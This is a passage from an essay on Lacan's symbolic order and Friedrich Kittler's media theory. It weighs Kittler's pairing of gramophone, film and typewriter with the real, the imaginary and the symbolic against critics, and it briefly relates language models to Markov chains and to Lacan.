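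The first accusation doesn't hold for the coin tosses. Matherat checked the derivations and confirmed the results, apart from some small slips. In one place Lacan allows a stretch of the chain to contain "zero or an odd number" of signs when it must contain at least one, probably because he wrote repetitions with dots instead of a stricter notation. The second accusation is harder to answer, because Lacan moves from the mathematics to the subject by analogy, and Plotnitsky's point about complex numbers doesn't address that.

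Liu's main thesis is that game theory, cybernetics and information theory supplied Lacan's mathematics and shaped his symbolic order, and that he gave only lip service to linguistics. Her best evidence is the shared interest in Poe's story. Guilbaud discussed its game of even and odd in 1949, 1953 and 1954, and Lacan said that he had noticed the cyberneticists making something of the story. She also compares Lacan's eight groups of three signs with a table of eight in Guilbaud's popular book, and with the eight trigrams of the Chinese *Book of Changes*, which Lacan, who had studied Chinese, mentioned in 1953. These parallels are weaker evidence, because anyone who lists all the groups of three that two signs can form will get eight.

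Liu's comparison with Shannon's telegraph is more telling. In Morse code one space cannot follow another, so Shannon drew a small network with two states, depending on whether the last symbol was a space. Lacan's network does the same for coin tosses. Liu therefore suggests that Kittler should have considered the telegraph as a model for the symbolic. But the comparison supports information theory better than game theory, because Lacan's chain has no opponent and no stakes. It also doesn't rule out linguistics, which also studies which elements can follow which. In the same years, Jakobson was using pluses and minuses to mark the features of speech sounds. Liu fairly replies that he was sorting sounds, while Lacan was studying random series. But Lacan was interested in what his series permit and exclude, and such rules are closer to a grammar than to a strategy.

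### Language models

A large language model produces text by calculating the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *LLMs Unplugged* (2026) traces the method to Andrey Markov, who studied sequences of letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913, and to Shannon, who generated imitation English from the frequencies of letters and then of longer and longer groups. Lacan's network is a very simple relative, in which recent symbols determine the state and chance picks the next move. Its output doesn't read like a language, as a language model's does, because its two possible moves are always equally likely, whereas a language model learns very unequal probabilities from an enormous quantity of text.

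It is less clear whether these models support Kittler's view. Berry (2026), in *Vector Theory*, recalls Kittler's claim that "there is no software", meaning that programs come down to voltage differences in the hardware. Berry thinks this suits an older kind of computing. A language model takes in separate tokens, turns them into vectors (long lists of numbers that locate each token relative to the others), and turns the result back into tokens. In between, he says, there are no symbols to read. Kittler's point about hardware still holds, because chips store and multiply those numbers as 0s and 1s. But someone who followed every switch would learn very little about why the model produced one word rather than another. Berry probably goes too far in saying there is nothing to read, since he acknowledges that researchers have found circuits in the weights that perform identifiable operations.

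Lacan's idea that language can run without an ego looks much stronger now than it did in 1955, but that doesn't settle whether such a machine has anything like an unconscious. The philosopher Alenka Zupančič asks whether people who uploaded so much language to AI systems also uploaded the unconscious at work in it. If the unconscious were only the combination of signs, the answer would be yes. Other writers who use Lacan's theory resist this conclusion. *When the Machine Free Associates* describes language models as a mechanical form of free association that lacks desire. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) compares the token with Lacan's signifier but finds that a signifier emerges from somebody's history, while a token emerges from the statistics of a body of text.

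## Gramophone, film and typewriter: the media behind Lacan's three orders

Somebody could have drawn Lacan's network in 1700, because drawing it takes only a coin and a pencil. But in the introduction to *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, Kittler argues that Lacan's division of experience into three orders became possible only after inventors had separated sound, moving images and writing in the late nineteenth century.

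Until 1877, Kittler says, Europeans could store things that happen in time only as texts or musical scores. Everything they stored had to pass through "the bottleneck of the signifier", a small stock of letters or notes, and whatever these couldn't record was lost. The Bible preserves the law that Moses received on Mount Sinai, but it only describes the sound of the thunder and the trumpet.

Kittler believes that by about 1800 educated people read so fluently that they seemed to see and hear what a book described. David Wellbery, in his foreword to Kittler's *Discourse Networks 1800/1900* (1985), traces this to the way children learned to read. The Bavarian school official Heinrich Stephani taught letters by their sounds, and educational writers of the time wanted mothers to give the first lessons. People who had learned this way still heard a voice when they read silently, and could easily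 take it for something natural.

Edison presented his phonograph in December 1877, Remington began making typewriters in the same decade, and audiences could watch projected films by 1895. Sounds, moving images and letters now each had their own device. Kittler calls Lacan's distinction between the real, the imaginary and the symbolic "the theory (or merely an historical effect)" of this separation.

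"Every theory has its historical a priori", Kittler adds. He takes the term from Michel Foucault, who used it for the conditions that make certain statements possible in a given period. Kittler finds these conditions in media. Foucault looked for them in the rules that govern what people write, and Kittler objects that Foucault worked in libraries and forgot that writing is itself a technology, so his histories stop just when gramophone records and films appear.

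### Gramophone and the real

In a phonograph, sound waves shake a membrane, and a needle attached to it cuts the movement into a turning cylinder. If Anna recites a poem into the horn, the cylinder records her words along with her breathing, a cough and the creak of the floor, which a written copy of the poem would leave out. According to Connor (2008), in *Scilicet*, Kittler pairs the gramophone with the real because it records sounds without selecting among them. Kittler describes the real as what neither the mirror nor the symbols can catch, the "physiological accidents and stochastic disorder of bodies".

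Kittler finds the same lack of selection in psychoanalysis. Freud let his patients babble, and he was often interested in a slip or a hesitation that a polite listener would ignore. In 1912 he gave the comparison some support by advising the analyst to adjust himself to the patient as a telephone receiver is adjusted to a microphone. But a telephone transmits speech without recording it, and in the same paper Freud advised against taking full notes during sessions.

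The gramophone also corresponds only loosely to Lacan's real. The real escapes both images and symbols, but anyone can replay Anna's cough, measure it or write "cough" in a transcript. The cylinder records a tremor that the knot in her stomach may have caused, but not the knot itself. Connor points out that noise usually becomes part of a voice, as the grain or timbre by which people recognise it, and that breakdowns into pure noise are rare. He suspects that the idea of a purely material voice is a fantasy.

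### Film and the imaginary

A film camera cuts a movement into still pictures, and a projector shows them fast enough that the movement looks continuous. Kittler compares this with Lacan's mirror stage, in which an infant who can barely control its limbs sees a complete body in the mirror. In both cases something in pieces appears whole. *When something ceases not to write itself* quotes Kittler's formula for the history of cinema: "Chopping or cutting in the real, fusion or flow in the imaginary". Kittler adds that film was the first medium to store the moving doubles that people mistake for themselves, and that Lacan filmed infants delighting in their reflections.

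The comparison is ingenious, but mirrors are much older than cinema, and Lacan's account of the infant at the mirror doesn't depend on film. A psychologist may film infants because it is a good way to record their behaviour, without having taken his theory of that behaviour from the camera.

Kittler also uses different criteria for the two devices. He assigns the phonograph to the real because of what it stores, but film to the imaginary because of what the audience sees. He cites the film theorist Rudolf Arnheim, who said that since photography people have expected a reproduction to be a product of the object itself. Light marks a film just as sound marks a cylinder, so by the criterion he uses for the phonograph, film should belong to the real too. If he had judged both by their effect on an audience, a record that makes a singer seem to be in the room would also belong to the imaginary.

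In *Rethinking the Materiality of Technical Media*, a published dialogue with van den Oever, Geoffrey Winthrop-Young calls the film section of *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* its weakest and says that Kittler thought so too. Winthrop-Young, who co-translated the book, thinks Kittler disliked the imaginary and wanted it out of the way so that he could concentrate on the real and the symbolic.

### Typewriter and the symbolic

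Of the three media, the typewriter best fits its order, the symbolic. Its letters, like Lacan's signifiers, are separate and come from a fixed set, and Kittler concludes that the symbolic "has the status of block letters".

Printers, however, had worked with a fixed stock of separate letters since the fifteenth century. Kittler mentions that Lacan illustrated the point with an "antiquated letter-box", presumably a printer's case of type. He answers that authors in the age of print still wrote by hand, in a continuous line that seemed to express the whole person, and that only the typewriter separated the body from the letters while the author was composing. This is a good reason to think that typing changed how writing felt, but a weaker one to think that nobody could conceive of language as a set of separate elements beforehand, since telegraph operators were already sending it that way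 in the 1840s. Clarke, who reviewed the book for *electronic book review*, notes that the telegraph and the daguerreotype fall outside its main period.

Clarke nevertheless calls the derivation of the three orders from three devices "an astonishing theoretical event", and says it grows more convincing as one gets used to Kittler's methods. The comparison does make Lacan's abstract terms much easier to picture, but this does not show that the devices explain how the distinction arose. In 1867, ten years before the phonograph, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided signs into likenesses, indices (which have a factual connection with their objects) and symbols (which depend on a general rule). His division differs from Lacan's but separates image, trace and code in a similar way. Kittler could reply that photography already existed, but he would then have to give up the claim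 that the distinction needed all three devices.

### From Freud's phonograph to Lacan's computer

The 1989 essay adds a second group of three, the functions of storage, transmission and computing. According to Mediamatic, Kittler holds that these reflect Lacan's separation of the orders. A record stores a song, a radio transmitter sends it elsewhere, and a computer can follow rules to work out new data from it. The review doesn't match each function to a particular order. Gramophone, film and typewriter can't be used to match them, because Kittler treats all three as ways of storing data.

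The functions do help explain what changed between Freud and Lacan. The mechanical devices of Freud's early career could store sights and sounds but could not amplify or transmit them. Electronic tubes made amplification possible in the early twentieth century, and large broadcasting networks followed. These networks distributed words, sounds and pictures but did not calculate with them. Wellbery says that Freud's model of the mind, his "psychic apparatus", is a writing machine. Such a machine records marks, but someone else has to decide what to do with them.

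In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine that needs no typist. It reads a strip of paper divided into squares, one square at a time. The content of the square and the machine's current state determine whether it writes or erases a mark, which way it moves and what state it enters next. To add one to a row of marks, for example, it moves right until it reaches an empty square, writes a mark there and stops. Kittler regards this machine as a typewriter reduced to its principle. With it, he writes, the symbolic "really turned into the world of the machine". Lacan could therefore compare the unconscious with a device in which, unlike in a phonograph or typewriter, symbols control what happens next.

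The dates limit how much of Lacan's theory this can explain. Neill, in *The Mirror Stage as Formative of the I Function*, dates the first version of the mirror stage to a congress in Marienbad in August 1936, and the revised version to Zurich in July 1949. Kingston University's *Imaginary/Symbolic/Real* confirms that Lacan began with the imaginary nature of the ego. Turing's paper appeared too late in 1936 to have influenced the Marienbad lecture, and Wiener and Shannon published their main works twelve years later. Kittler's claim in the essay that psychoanalysis is inconceivable without cybernetics therefore can't be true of the part of Lacan's theory that deals with the imaginary.

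Kittler's best reply is that the earlier book does not depend on cybernetics. Films, records and typewriters were familiar by 1936, so they could have influenced Lacan from the start, and the computer could have changed his idea of the symbolic later. This saves both claims, but it makes the second much narrower than Kittler's wording. Kittler also observed, in a passage Clarke quotes, that Lacan named his works after the media in which they appeared: *Écrits* (writings), *Seminar*, *Radiophonie* and *Television*. The titles show that Lacan was alert to media, but the last two date from the 1970s, long after he had distinguished the three orders.

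Kittler's account of the computer raises a further difficulty. He says digital technology turns sounds, images and texts into numbers, and so abolishes the differences between media. If Lacan's orders are an effect of those differences, they should now lose their basis. Winthrop-Young makes a similar point about Arnheim's idea of an image that its object produces, noting that a computer can now render a tree that never existed and nobody can tell it from a photograph of a real one. Yet people still mistake images for themselves and fail to put their feelings into words. Either the three orders do not depend on separate media, or they will outlast the conditions that made Lacan's theory possible.

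### So-called Man

Kittler's post-humanism combines this history with the two arguments he found in Lacan's seminar. If a camera in an empty world can have consciousness, consciousness does not require a self. If symbols can follow laws that no speaker made, language does not require one either. And if the images and symbols in people's minds depend on media, historians have to explain so-called Man and cannot use him to explain anything else. Gane (2005), in *Radical Post-humanism*, calls this position "media materialism" and traces it to Lacan, Foucault, the information theory of Shannon and Warren Weaver, and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan.

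In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory with lists of nonsense syllables, counting how many times he had to see a list before he knew it by heart. Wellbery treats the experiment as central to Kittler's account because it measured memory without regard to meaning or to the personality of the person remembering. Meanwhile, physiologists were locating speech and other abilities in particular parts of the brain, and engineers were building devices that took over some of the same tasks. Kittler writes that, as a result, so-called Man "is split up into physiology and information technology".

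Kant held that an "I think" must be able to accompany everything a person is aware of. *Michel Foucault, Friedrich Kittler, and the interminable half-life of “so-called man”* (Sutherland and Patsoura, 2017) quotes Kittler as saying that this "I think" "presumably only accompanied one's readings". He means that Kant mistook the experience of a fluent reader for the structure of every mind. Stephani's lessons make this more plausible than it sounds, since they may well have changed how people experienced their own thoughts. But this doesn't show that the lessons created the person who had the thoughts, and Anna was aware of many things before she could read.

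Kittler moves from description to a claim about what minds are when he writes that people and computers are both "run by programs". Ebbinghaus had shown that memory can be studied without regard to who is remembering. That is a fact about a method, but Kittler treats it as a discovery about the person. He does the same with Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a human being and a computer and has to decide which is which. Kittler writes that in this game "so-called Man coincides with his simulation". But he also notes that the judge sees only typed text. On his own scheme, typing removes the face, which belongs to the imaginary, and the voice, which belongs to the real, so the game could show only that a machine equals people in the symbolic.

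Wellbery defends Kittler against the suspicion that he does not care about people. In Wellbery's view, Kittler replaces the subject with the body, on which schools, clinics and machines leave their marks, and sympathises with those who suffer most from them. This is a fair account of the tone of *Discourse Networks*. But sympathy for those who suffer makes it harder to do without the self, because pain matters to the person who feels it.

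Sutherland and Patsoura think that Man returns to Kittler's theory in another way. They argue that he studies media because media make human experience what it is, so human experience remains the centre of his theory. He even said in a later lecture that the history of technology is not too inhuman to matter to people. Kittler could reasonably answer that studying media for their effects on people does not make people the cause of media, just as a doctor who studies a disease because it harms patients does not make the patients its cause.

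### Archives and influencing machines

Henning Schmidgen (2019) argues in *Successful Paranoia* that Lacan's influence made Kittler a poorer historian of technology because it taught him to look for the internal logic of discourse. Kittler therefore relied on histories written by others, did no original research in archives or museums, and treated figures such as the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz through anecdotes. Schmidgen concludes that this approach reinforces a philosophical idealism in which symbolic structures replace the material culture of science.

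Winthrop-Young defends Kittler against a similar complaint from van den Oever by asking how many other media theorists of the 1980s and early 1990s studied synthesizers, assembled their own switchboards or taught programming. Kittler certainly knew more about circuits than most of his critics did, but that doesn't guarantee he was right about how people used the devices or who influenced whom.

Winthrop-Young gives an example. *Discourse Networks* describes literature around 1800 as a circuit in which women inspire men to write and then read the results, but rarely write themselves. Many more women wrote than Kittler allowed, and he mistook the later silence about them for their absence. Existing feminist scholarship would have corrected this elegant account. The match between three orders and three devices is similarly elegant, which is a reason to ask for evidence from Lacan's own papers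 and reading.

Connor's criticism begins with the German judge Daniel Paul Schreber, whose memoir of his mental illness gave *Discourse Networks* its German title, *Aufschreibesysteme*, or "writing-down systems". Schreber believed that mindless creatures on distant planets were writing down all his thoughts. When he had the same thought twice, he heard the words "We have already got this." Kittler reads the delusion as an accurate picture of the recording technology of its time. Connor replies that people have always used media as metaphors for the mind. He says that Schreber was mad because he took the metaphor literally, and that Kittler risks making the same mistake.

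Connor also gives a historical counterexample. James Tilly Matthews, a patient in a London asylum around 1800, believed that a machine was controlling his thoughts. This was more than seventy years before the phonograph, when, according to Kittler, people thought of language as the natural voice of the soul. Connor adds two similar cases, John Perceval in 1838 and Friedrich Krauß in 1852.

One could reply that technology may give a delusion its details even if it does not produce the delusion. Matthews's machine, which he called the Air Loom, worked with gases and magnetism, as one would expect of a machine imagined in his day. Connor mentions that Kittler later moved towards what he called "recursive history", in which the same forms return in different periods with new effects. His example was the siren, which began as a singer in Greek myth and became an alarm signal in 1819. This model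 fits Matthews and Schreber better than a sudden break around 1880, but it means the phonograph can't explain why people believe machines control their minds.

### Do media determine what people think?

Kittler begins *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* by stating that media "determine our situation". Mediamatic's reviewer warns that anyone who develops this idea consistently will arrive at a version of economic determinism with machines in place of the economy. Winthrop-Young is impatient with this charge, which he thinks people often use as an excuse for not reading further. He points out that Kittler's book draws much of its material from stories and other texts by writers encountering the new devices for the first time. These sources make the book richer than its opening sentence, but a writer's astonishment at the phonograph does not show how much the phonograph determined.

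Sutherland and Patsoura quote a question from Winthrop-Young's book on Kittler: if ways of thinking change because media change, "why do media change?" They find that Kittler either gives no answer or appeals to military needs and inventors of genius. But his account of the typewriter, the device he places behind the symbolic, suggests that it succeeded partly for commercial reasons. Edison turned down the chance to develop it, and Remington took it up because its weapons sales had fallen after the American Civil War and the company needed something else to sell.

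If "determine" means only that media make certain ideas possible, Kittler is not a determinist, but he has not explained very much. Millions of people went to the cinema and owned gramophones in 1936, and only Lacan went on to distinguish the three orders. If "determine" means that media are enough to produce the ideas, Kittler has to explain why nobody else had them.

Mediamatic's reviewer also thinks that critics who reject the idea that technology sets the conditions of thought will find it hard to avoid returning to a self that stands outside history and uses its tools as it likes. But other positions are possible. Sutherland and Patsoura mention N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who builds on Kittler's work but rejects his one-way causation, arguing that bodies and machines shape each other.
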